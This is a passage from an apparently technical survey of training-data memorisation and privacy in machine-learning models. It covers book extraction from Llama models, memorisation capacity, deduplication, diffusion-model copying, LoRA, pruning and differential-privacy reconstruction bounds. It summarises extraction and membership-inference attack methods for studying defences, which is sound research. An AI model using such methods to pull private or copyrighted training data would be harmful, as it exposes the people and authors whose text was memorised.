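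Averages like these can hide very heavy memorisation of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The table shows how much of two novels falls within continuations that a model would produce with at least the stated probability.

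| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Larger models generally memorised more, but the two Llama models, which are almost the same size, memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*. On *Sandman Slim*, the smallest model memorised the most at the higher threshold. Results for most of the 200 books were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Across the full collection they came from, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences.

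Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with just "Mr. and Mrs. D", had it continue from its own output, and obtained a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*. They intervened only to insert a chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extended this work to commercial systems. It counts only near-verbatim matches long enough to make memorisation by far the most plausible explanation.

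Choosing a smaller model could reduce extraction but would usually lower quality. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on doctor-patient conversations, and the 8-billion-parameter model consistently scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter one. The loss would be harder to accept in a general-purpose model than in a two-class head, because developers make general-purpose models large to improve them.

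### How many bits a model can hold

The counting argument for classifiers compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. For language models, researchers have measured the storage directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define what a model has memorised about a text $x$ as the number of bits it saves in compressing $x$, beyond what general knowledge of the language would save. A reference model stands in for the general knowledge, so the estimate is

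$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

Suppose the reference model needs 3 bits per token to encode a 50-token passage, or 150 bits in all. If the trained model produces the passage with a probability of 0.1%, it needs only 10 bits, so it has memorised 140 bits of the passage.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can memorise by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. The models memorised small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

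Capacity per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made a similar measurement with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In both studies, however, total capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

If capacity is fixed, the average capacity per example falls in proportion to $1/n$. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.56 billion parameters on text training sets of three sizes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 5.6 billion bits. The table shows this capacity divided by the number of examples, along with the F1 score of a simple membership inference attack. The F1 score combines the attack's false alarms and misses, and 50% is no better than guessing.

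| Training examples | Capacity per example | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 297 bits | 95.9% |
| 76.8 million | 73 bits | 71.1% |
| 170.7 million | 33 bits | 54.6% |

Modern language models are trained on far more text than they can memorize. One Llama 3 model, for example, has 8 billion parameters, which can store about 28.8 billion bits, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.12 bits for a 64-token example, so a reconstruction attack should fail on an average example.

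Morris and colleagues also tested extraction on deduplicated text. With very small training sets, they could extract every example by prompting the model with its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for text outside the training set, so the remaining successes came from the model predicting the text without having memorized it. Membership inference still worked in some cases where they could extract nothing, with scores as high as 97%.

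More data also improved the models once the training set exceeded their capacity. Their loss on new text rose as the set approached that capacity, then fell quickly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to learn what they have in common.

The average does not protect every passage, however, because a model can use its capacity unevenly. The 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 206 million passages of 50 tokens at 140 bits each, which is only 0.07% of its training text. A book of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, needs 300,000 bits. That is the capacity of about 83,000 parameters, or roughly a millionth of a 70-billion-parameter model.

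### Diluting sensitive text

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution by planting text, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions, in otherwise identical training sets. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They chose at random which items to leave out and which to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in memorisation could not come from some texts being easier to memorise than others.

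For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all tests than those trained on 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one, and after fewer copies. Training on five times as much text takes about five times as much computing, which is a lot for privacy alone, but developers often want the extra text anyway because it improves the model.

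Dilution worked well for text that appeared once but hardly at all for text that appeared often. Wei and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. For passages from little-known books, the best attack ranked a passage planted once above an unseen one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 62% for passages planted four times, 81% for 16 times and 99.6% for 64 times.

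The timing of the copies mattered too. In models with 1 billion parameters, text planted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace by the end. The models memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training. This takes no extra computation, but the developer has to know which text is sensitive, and could remove it instead.

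*Apertus* (2025), which describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, reports signs of the opposite effect. Book passages introduced in the first 9 trillion tokens seemed more strongly memorised than those introduced in the next 3 trillion. The models were trained with a method that suppresses recitation, so recall was low for both groups. Still, the result is a reason to test the order of the data at full scale before relying on it.

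### Repeated text and deduplication

Collecting more text does not dilute a passage if it also brings in more copies of that passage. If a developer collects five times as many web pages, the share of the training set taken up by a private letter posted once falls to a fifth of what it was, but a famous speech quoted on many sites may appear five times as often and so keep the same share. Cooper and colleagues saw the effect of such copies in Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, they could extract only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

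Training also favours memorising repeated text. Memorising a passage that occurs 256 times takes no more capacity than memorising one that occurs once, but it lowers the loss far more because the passage adds 256 terms to the loss. The copies also counteract forgetting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed the Pythia models through training and found that updates from other text and from weight decay tended to work against memorisation of heavily repeated passages. It attributes the models' memorisation of these passages to each new copy restoring what the model was losing.

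Deduplication removes extra copies of repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same web text, with and without deduplication. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original text, deduplication cut the share they could extract from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for passages that occurred more than about 100 times. They suspect that such passages have many slightly different copies, some of which the filter misses.

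Filtering also misses facts that different texts state in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on varied paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and could still extract personal details. When the number of repeats was high and the attacker knew only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model leaked more after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. A hospital that removes duplicate letters from its training data may therefore still expose a patient described in many different letters.

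Deduplication is unlikely to reduce model quality and may improve it. Carlini and colleagues note that repeated text is often low-quality, and Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became significantly worse once repeated data exceeded 3% of the training set. Deduplication therefore works well alongside a larger training set, which protects text that occurs once.

### When image generators begin to copy

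Many image generators are diffusion models. The developer adds random noise to pictures and trains a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

A network that did this task perfectly on its training set would only ever produce training pictures. In a simplified version, let $x$ be one of the training pictures $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each pixel. The guess with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training pictures,

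$$w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_n a_n, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-a_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-a_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training picture, so the last steps produce a copy of it. A useful generator therefore must not match this solution exactly.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a large training set delays copying. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures, measured their quality and looked for copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

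For a network with 4 million parameters, quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training picture, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and nearly 10 million for 32,768. A developer who stops training after quality peaks but before copying begins gets good pictures and no detected copies. Unlike with the DINO head, stopping early does not reduce quality by this measure.

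Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying even when every step used the whole set. The network had then seen each picture equally often at a given step, whatever the size of the set, so the delay is not just a result of showing each picture less often. They attribute it to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the function that copies the training set has a sharp feature around every picture. With more pictures, this function becomes more irregular and takes longer to learn.

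Doubling a network's width halved both the training time needed to reach good quality and the time before the network began copying training data. A developer who trains a wider network for the same number of steps may therefore pass the point where copying begins without noticing. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, copying should not begin however long training lasts.

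These networks had at most 16 million parameters, and commercial generators are far larger. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images. Checking 10,000 outputs can also miss rare copies, and does not test whether an attacker with the weights could recover images that the model never generates on its own.

### Weight decay in language models

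For small classifiers, weight decay helps an attacker who has only the weights, because it removes the random starting weights. In language models, however, it seems to help the model forget training data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters at several strengths of weight decay. As weight decay increased, the gap between the loss on training text and on new text shrank steadily. The paper also cites earlier work in which weight decay made models forget individual test questions they had seen in training.

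The same steady shrinking of the weights can explain both effects. A small classifier trains on the same examples thousands of times, and each pass renews their contributions to the weights. A language model may train on a passage only once, so the passage's contribution fades just as the starting weights do. With a constant step size of 0.0003 and a penalty of 0.1, that contribution would halve about every 23,000 steps. Repetition would renew the contribution of text that recurs often, which fits the results on repeated passages.

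Dropping weight decay is therefore poor advice for a language model whose main risk is extraction by prompting. The evidence is indirect, though, because a smaller gap in average loss does not show that fewer passages are extractable. No one has measured how weight decay affects an attack that solves for a language model's training text from its weights. Dropping weight decay could also reduce quality, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* mainly found that weight decay makes models better at learning new information later.

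A more direct method is to leave some tokens out of the loss. The developer skips the same tokens every time a passage appears, so the model never learns to predict them. If it gets one wrong while reciting the passage, the error throws off the text that follows. The Apertus developers trained their models this way and planted book passages in the training data at different frequencies. Recitation stayed at the level expected without memorisation, however often a passage had appeared. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes the method as preserving language ability. It also found that training 1-billion-parameter models in smaller batches reduced recitation, mostly of passages seen more than 32 times. A model trained with either method might still reveal a fact in other words.

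### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune a language model by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of changing all its weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha B A ,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Only $A$ and $B$ are trained. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and a rank $r$ of 16, that means 24,576 parameters instead of 589,824, or about 4%. The method is therefore a way of using fewer parameters for the private data while keeping a large model.

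Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each and ran them through a plagiarism detector. When each training text appeared 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the outputs of a fully fine-tuned model. It found almost none when the models were fine-tuned with adapters, regardless of the number of repeats or the size of the model. Training only the last layers gave results similar to those with adapters, whereas the earlier comparison found that training only the head was the riskiest option.

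Wang and Li used a weak attack that prompted the models with only a start-of-text marker. Carlini and colleagues extracted far more when they supplied part of the passage, so someone who knows how a patient's record begins might extract more from an adapter. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed. If the original model is public, anyone who obtains the adapter also knows exactly how the private data changed the weights, which is the information that attacks on fine-tuned classifiers use.

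Fine-tuning with an adapter seems to give only slightly lower quality than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 medical conversations, a score for overlap with the doctors' real answers rose from 0.208 before fine-tuning to 0.214 with full fine-tuning and 0.213 with an adapter. But neither method changed the score much, so this test could not have revealed much of a loss. On the scientific papers, raising the adapter's rank and scaling factor together from 16 to 32 improved a similar score from 0.585 to 0.592, and no output came close enough to a training text to count as a match. Adding dropout usually made outputs even less similar to the training texts, with little loss of quality.

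### Pruning a trained model

*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that pruning more of a language model's weights reduced memorisation more, and that pruning across the whole network had the largest effect. Pruning layer by layer, or only in the deeper layers, did less damage to the model's ability to predict text.

Reducing memorisation is of little use if the model can no longer write. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. In one comparison on GPT-2 XL, removing heads at random left 330 training sequences extractable, while removing those that mattered least to a benchmark left 473. But in a related test, random removal cut the model's accuracy at predicting words from 61% to 20%. Choosing heads by their importance preserved performance on the benchmark used to choose them, and sometimes improved it.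 A developer would still need to check other tasks, because heads that contribute little to one benchmark may matter for others.

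## Differential privacy as the comparison

The evidence for each simple defence is that particular attacks failed against it, and Oz and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might defeat all four. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows every other training example. Developers get this guarantee by adding random noise during or after training. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, so a simple defence is worth having only if it gives similar protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

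### The definition

Let $M$ be a training algorithm that makes random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. At a budget of 0.1, swapping one person's example for another can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At a budget of 8, the factor is nearly 3,000. For a training set of $n$ examples, $\delta$ has to be far below $1/n$, because an algorithm that published each example with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition.

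A variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy is easier to use with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. It compares the two distributions of trained models, $P$ and $Q$, by their Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \int \Big(\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big)^{\alpha} dQ ,$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The algorithm has budget $\rho$ if $D_\alpha(M(D)\,\|\,M(D')) \le \rho\,\alpha$ for every pair of neighbouring training sets and every $\alpha > 1$. From here on, $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ denote privacy budgets, no longer an equation's error and the strength of weight decay.

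For Gaussian noise, the budget has a simple formula. Suppose that changing one example moves the trained weights by a distance of at most $\Delta$, and that the developer adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so only the size of the shift relative to the noise matters. A budget of $\rho$ implies $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\log(1/\delta)}$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, for example, $\rho = 1.05$ gives $\varepsilon = 8$.

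### Clipping and noise

Nobody knows in advance how far one example can move the weights of a neural network, so the usual method, called DP-SGD, limits the movement at every training step. For each example in a batch of $B$, the developer computes the gradient of the loss, $u_i$, and shortens it to a fixed length $C$ if it is longer. This is called clipping. The developer then adds noise to the sum and updates the weights:

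$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i u_i \min\{1,\, C/\lVert u_i\rVert\} + \sigma C z\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight. Adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most $C$, so a step that uses the whole training set costs $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The costs of successive steps add up, which is why private training often stops early. Choosing each batch at random lowers the cost, because most steps then do not use a given example at all.

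The noise does not depend on the batch size, but the sum of gradients grows with the batch, so larger batches give more accurate private models. Private models are less accurate when the training set is too small for large batches. Clipping also requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes more time and memory than ordinary training, though this makes little difference for a small head trained on stored embeddings.

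### Hiding a record's presence and hiding its contents

A privacy budget too weak to hide whether someone is in the training set may still prevent an attacker from reconstructing their data. Suppose an attacker has subtracted everything they know from a model's weights and is left with one private embedding of 768 numbers plus noise. The embedding's numbers are independent Gaussian draws that give it a typical length of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each number. Replacing a blank record with the embedding shifts the result by 10, so $\rho = 10^2/2 = 50$. This converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 98 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, far above the budgets of 1 to 8 that developers usually aim for.

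An attacker with a candidate embedding can test whether it is the private one or the record is blank by measuring how far the noisy vector extends in the candidate's direction. The result is about 10 if the candidate is the private embedding and about 0 if the record is blank, with noise that has a standard deviation of only 1. A cut-off at 5 gives the wrong answer about once in 3.5 million attempts.

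An attacker without a candidate has to estimate all 768 numbers. A typical number is about 0.36 in size, and the noise on it is nearly three times as large, so even the best estimate has 88% of the squared error of guessing zero everywhere. Membership inference is easier because it combines the evidence from all 768 numbers to make a single yes-or-no decision, rather than estimating each number.

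The protection depends on the attacker knowing little about the record beforehand. An attacker with a list of a million possible embeddings could test each one and would almost always pick the right one. A privacy budget of 50 also allows up to 72 bits about the record to leak. That is too little for a picture but enough for a diagnosis or a seven-character number plate, which takes about 36 bits.

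### Limits on any reconstruction attack

Balle and colleagues, who introduced the informed attacker, also proved a bound on how often such an attacker can succeed. Let $\kappa$ be the highest chance that a guess made without seeing the model would land within a chosen distance of the private example. If $\log(1/\kappa)$ is larger than $\rho$, the chance of landing that close after seeing the model is at most

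$$\exp\!\Big(-\big(\sqrt{\log(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{\rho}\,\big)^2\Big).$$

With $\rho = 1$, a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly rises to at most about one in 1,600. But $\kappa$ is hard to find for real data, because nobody has a formula for the chance of guessing a photograph.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo et al., 2022) instead bounds the error of a reconstruction through the attack's bias and variance. This bound rules out reconstruction only at fairly small privacy budgets. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives tighter limits for DP-SGD. Maciazek and Allison note that an attack that uses the gradients from every training step comes close to these limits. Attackers who see only the final weights do much worse, so developers may be able to stop them with far less noise than the theory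 requires.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, replaced the chance of a lucky guess with the entropy of the private example, a measure of how uncertain the attacker is about it beforehand. Let $x$ be the example, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\hat x$ the attacker's reconstruction. Scale $x$ so that its average squared length is $d$, and let $h$ be the entropy of the result. Then for any training algorithm with budget $\rho$ and any attack,

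$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{d}\,(h-\rho)\Big).$$

The left side is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who guesses zero everywhere. The proof has two steps. First, a budget of $\rho$ limits the information the trained model carries about the example to $\rho$ units (each about 1.44 bits), and an attacker cannot increase that amount by processing the model. Second, information theory gives the smallest average error anyone can achieve with that much information about a source of entropy $h$.

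If the $d$ numbers are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and equal variance, the right side simplifies to $e^{-2\rho/d}$. In the example above, this is $e^{-100/768}$, or 88%, and the best estimate almost exactly achieves it. The error is at least 82% at $\rho = d/10$ and at least 14% at $\rho = d$. Such data therefore cannot be reconstructed accurately unless the budget is at least comparable to the number of dimensions.

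The bound holds for neural networks as well as linear models, and it covers weights-only attackers, who know less than the informed attacker. But it assumes that the missing example is independent of the others. A patient with ten scans in the training set gets much weaker protection, because together the scans can move the weights ten times as far, which multiplies $\rho$ by up to 100. The bound also limits only the average error, so an attacker could still recover one small, sensitive detail exactly.

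### An attack on noisy linear regression

A lower limit on the error might underestimate or overestimate what attackers can do. To test this, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues designed an attack on private linear regression that is a noisy version of the closed-form attack on linear heads. The developer trains with weight decay of strength $\mu$ and a loss whose derivative never exceeds $C$, which limits the influence of any one example. The developer then adds Gaussian noise once, to the finished weights.

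If every example has length at most $R$, changing one of $n$ examples moves the noiseless weights by at most $2RC/(\mu n)$. By the formula for Gaussian noise, a budget of $\rho$ then requires a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt2\,RC}{\mu\, n\sqrt{\rho}} .$$

As in the noiseless attack, the attacker adds up the gradients of the known examples and of the weight decay. Because the weights are noisy, the sum is a multiple of the missing example plus a random vector. The attacker then rescales the sum to length $R$.

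The missing example contributes a vector of length up to $CR$. The noise in the weights has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, and computing the sum multiplies it by roughly $n$ when $\mu$ is near 1 and there are at least about $d$ examples. The noise-to-signal ratio is then about $\sqrt{2d/\rho}$, so the relative squared error of the reconstruction is at most a constant times $d/\rho$, apart from uncertainty about the vector's exact length and sign. A wrong sign produces a photographic negative.

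The size of the training set cancels out of this ratio. A larger set makes each example's effect smaller, but it also lets the developer add less noise for the same budget. For a fixed $\rho$, more data therefore improves the model's accuracy without making this attack harder.

Together, the bound and the attack show that reconstruction from private linear regression changes from impossible to easy around $\rho = d$. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues saw this change in synthetic data with 10 to 10,000 dimensions, and in pictures of elephants and pandas shrunk to between 12 and 12,288 numbers. When they plotted the error against $\rho/d$, the curves for different picture sizes lay on top of each other, though each point averages only three or six attacks.

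Real pictures vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, which makes the safe budget smaller. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues proved that if all the data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the transition moves to around $\rho = s$. The attacker can project the noisy result onto the subspace, which removes the noise in every other direction. In the noisy embedding example, if the embedding's length of 10 were spread over only 20 known directions, the best estimate's squared error would be 17% of that from guessing zero, compared with 88% before.

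On CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, the attacker estimated the main directions from the 7,999 known examples. The error again depended on $\rho/s$, but with only ten directions it stopped falling at large budgets, because ten cannot capture all of a picture's detail. A developer therefore cannot set a budget by counting pixels. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who might know of curved structure in the data, which no flat subspace describes.

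The matching attack exists only for linear regression with noise added at the end. For DP-SGD and neural networks, the bound still rules out accurate reconstruction at small enough budgets, but reconstruction may remain difficult at budgets well above those. The same is true for attackers who do not know the rest of the training set.

### Private heads trained on a few pictures

Private training loses the most accuracy when data are scarce. Maciazek and Allison measured this loss for heads on frozen backbones, using the attack in which a second network learns to turn a classifier's weights into a picture. They made 2.56 million imitation classifiers to train that network. The attack does not require the classifier to have converged, and it worked about equally well after 1 pass over the data and after 512. Maciazek and Allison expect that even a little noise would disrupt attacks based on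 the stationarity equation, so their attack is a harder test of private training.

The attack counted as defeated when it matched a training picture at most 1.5% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 1%. By then, the reconstructions had lost most details of the original pictures.

| Pictures | Training examples | Largest budget $\varepsilon$ that defeated the attack | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
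|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 7.2 | More than 30 |
| Handwritten digits | 40 | 6.0 | Slightly more than 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.5 | More than 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 41.8 | Slightly more than 10 |

With ten examples, each one supplies about a tenth of what the model learns, so noise large enough to hide one example also hides much of what the model learns from the others. Even with this much noise, the formal guarantee was weak, because Maciazek and Allison set $\delta$ to $n^{-1.1}$, which is about 8% for ten examples.

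These budgets are small compared with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, yet the attack succeeds at somewhat larger ones. This is probably because the attack only has to produce a resemblance, not an exact copy, and its network has already learned what pictures of each class look like. It therefore needs much less information from the weights than an attack without that knowledge. A developer who assumes from the $\rho = d$ transition that a budget in the thousands is safe could still leak recognisable likenesses.

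At this scale, the other simple defences look better than differential privacy. Going from 10 examples to 40 made the same attack much less successful without any noise, and it should also improve accuracy. Tobaben and colleagues point out that private heads often lose almost no accuracy with thousands of examples per class and a good backbone. A developer with only a few dozen medical images can't enlarge the training set or train a private head under those conditions.

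### Private language models

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At release, it was the largest differentially private model with public weights. Its privacy budget is $\varepsilon = 2$ with $\delta = 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

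The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It did not complete any of them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had reproduced some text. Private training also lowered the model's benchmark scores, shown below as percentages. ARC-E consists of easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a description, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

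| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The largest gap is on trivia, as one would expect if the noise mainly prevents a model from learning facts that appear in few documents.

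The private model, VaultGemma, also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 in the text it generates. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average factuality score on scientific topics was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, not one person or one document. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For all seven together, the budget could be as high as 14, with a larger $\delta$. The guarantee is also weaker for a fact that appears in many different documents, as with the patient mentioned in many letters.

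Many developers would prefer to apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a public model, which takes far less computing. Sinha and colleagues warn that this gives a false sense of security, because the public model may already have memorised personal data and private fine-tuning does not erase it. Training only the head with differential privacy, on top of a backbone trained without it, has the same weakness.

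### Comparing defences at equal accuracy

Classifiers trained from scratch still lose considerable accuracy when given a meaningful privacy guarantee. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) note that current methods could not combine a privacy budget of 8 or less with high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Supporters of simpler defences often cite this limitation to argue that theirs offer a better compromise between privacy and accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tested five such defences with membership inference and found that the original evaluations had understated leakage by about a factor of ten.

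One problem was averaging leakage over the whole training set. Aerni and colleagues illustrate it with an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else completely. Its average leakage approaches zero as the dataset grows, but that person still has no privacy. The problem is milder in real models. With a standard CIFAR-10 model, an attacker who wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members identified 4% of members on average, but identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time.

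Measuring this for one picture required training 20,000 models. For a test that needed only 64 models, Aerni and colleagues planted 500 unusual examples, such as pictures with wrong labels. One of the defences trains its final model only on synthetic pictures, which look nothing like the private ones. The attack identified 72% of the planted examples under this defence, even though it had seemed among the safest on average.

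Other evaluations used attacks that were not tailored to the defence. For example, one of the five methods trains a backbone on the private pictures without their labels, then adds a linear classifier. Standard attacks on the classifier revealed little, but an attack on the backbone identified up to 65% of planted pictures that differed from the rest of the data.

Earlier evaluations had compared new defences with poorly tuned private training. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored the formal guarantee. With a privacy budget above 3,000, it reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of the five defences was slightly less accurate and leaked ten times as much about membership in the training set. With a budget above $10^8$, DP-SGD reached 91%, and the defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two defences reached 92–93% but leaked much more.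 DP-SGD also gave poor protection when tuned to reach about 92%.

A budget above 3,000 guarantees almost nothing about membership and may not guarantee anything useful about reconstruction. An $\varepsilon$ of 3,000 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 2,650, which is close to the transition for data that vary in all 3,072 directions and probably far past it for photographs. The protection that Aerni and colleagues measured is therefore empirical, like that of any simple defence. It probably arises because clipping and noise limit the influence of unusual examples, which are the most exposed in ordinary training.

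The evidence for the four defences has the same weaknesses. Oz and colleagues counted recoveries across the whole training set, so a low count could hide a few people whose pictures an attacker recovers almost every time. They did not adapt their attack to linear or narrow heads, and did not compare the results with noisy training at the same accuracy. That comparison would take little compute for heads on stored embeddings. Aerni and colleagues measured membership inference, so the ranking might differ for reconstruction.

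### Model size and weight decay in private training

Private training undermines the case for using fewer parameters. DP-SGD adds noise whose total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so many researchers expected large models to lose more accuracy. Earlier bounds on the loss were useless for models with more parameters than examples, so some developers trained fewer parameters.

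Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that in random-features models the loss need not grow with size. They compared private training, with clipping, noise and early stopping, with ordinary training. With high probability, the difference in error on new data is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{n\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac dn} + \sqrt{\frac{n}{d^{3/2}}} ,$$

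apart from logarithmic factors. The number of parameters $p$ does not appear. It only has to be large enough, at least on the order of $n^2$. Although a larger model receives more noise in total, only the part of the noise that lies along an input's features changes the prediction for that input.

The theorem applies when $n$ is much larger than $d$ but much smaller than $d^{3/2}$. In this range, extra examples barely improve ordinary training, because the model can learn all it can from about $d$ examples until $n$ becomes much larger. The surplus examples can therefore average out the noise. For $d = 768$, the range lies between 768 and about 21,000 examples, so a head trained on 100 embeddings is outside it. Even with 4,000 examples and a privacy budget of 1, the three terms add up to more than 1, which is no better than the error of a model that always outputs zero. The theorem describes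 a trend for very large problems, so it does not guarantee that a particular developer can add privacy without losing accuracy.

Experiments suggest that the trend holds more widely. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer ReLU networks with differential privacy on 50,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy rose with network size up to about 100,000 parameters, then stayed level up to about 10 million. They also cite work in which larger models, after careful tuning, were more accurate under private training on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

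Since $n$ exceeds $d$ in the theorem, a model with $n^2$ parameters has more than $dn$, which puts it above the reconstruction threshold for ordinary training. A developer who can use differential privacy therefore has little reason to shrink the model to protect privacy, and may lose accuracy by doing so.

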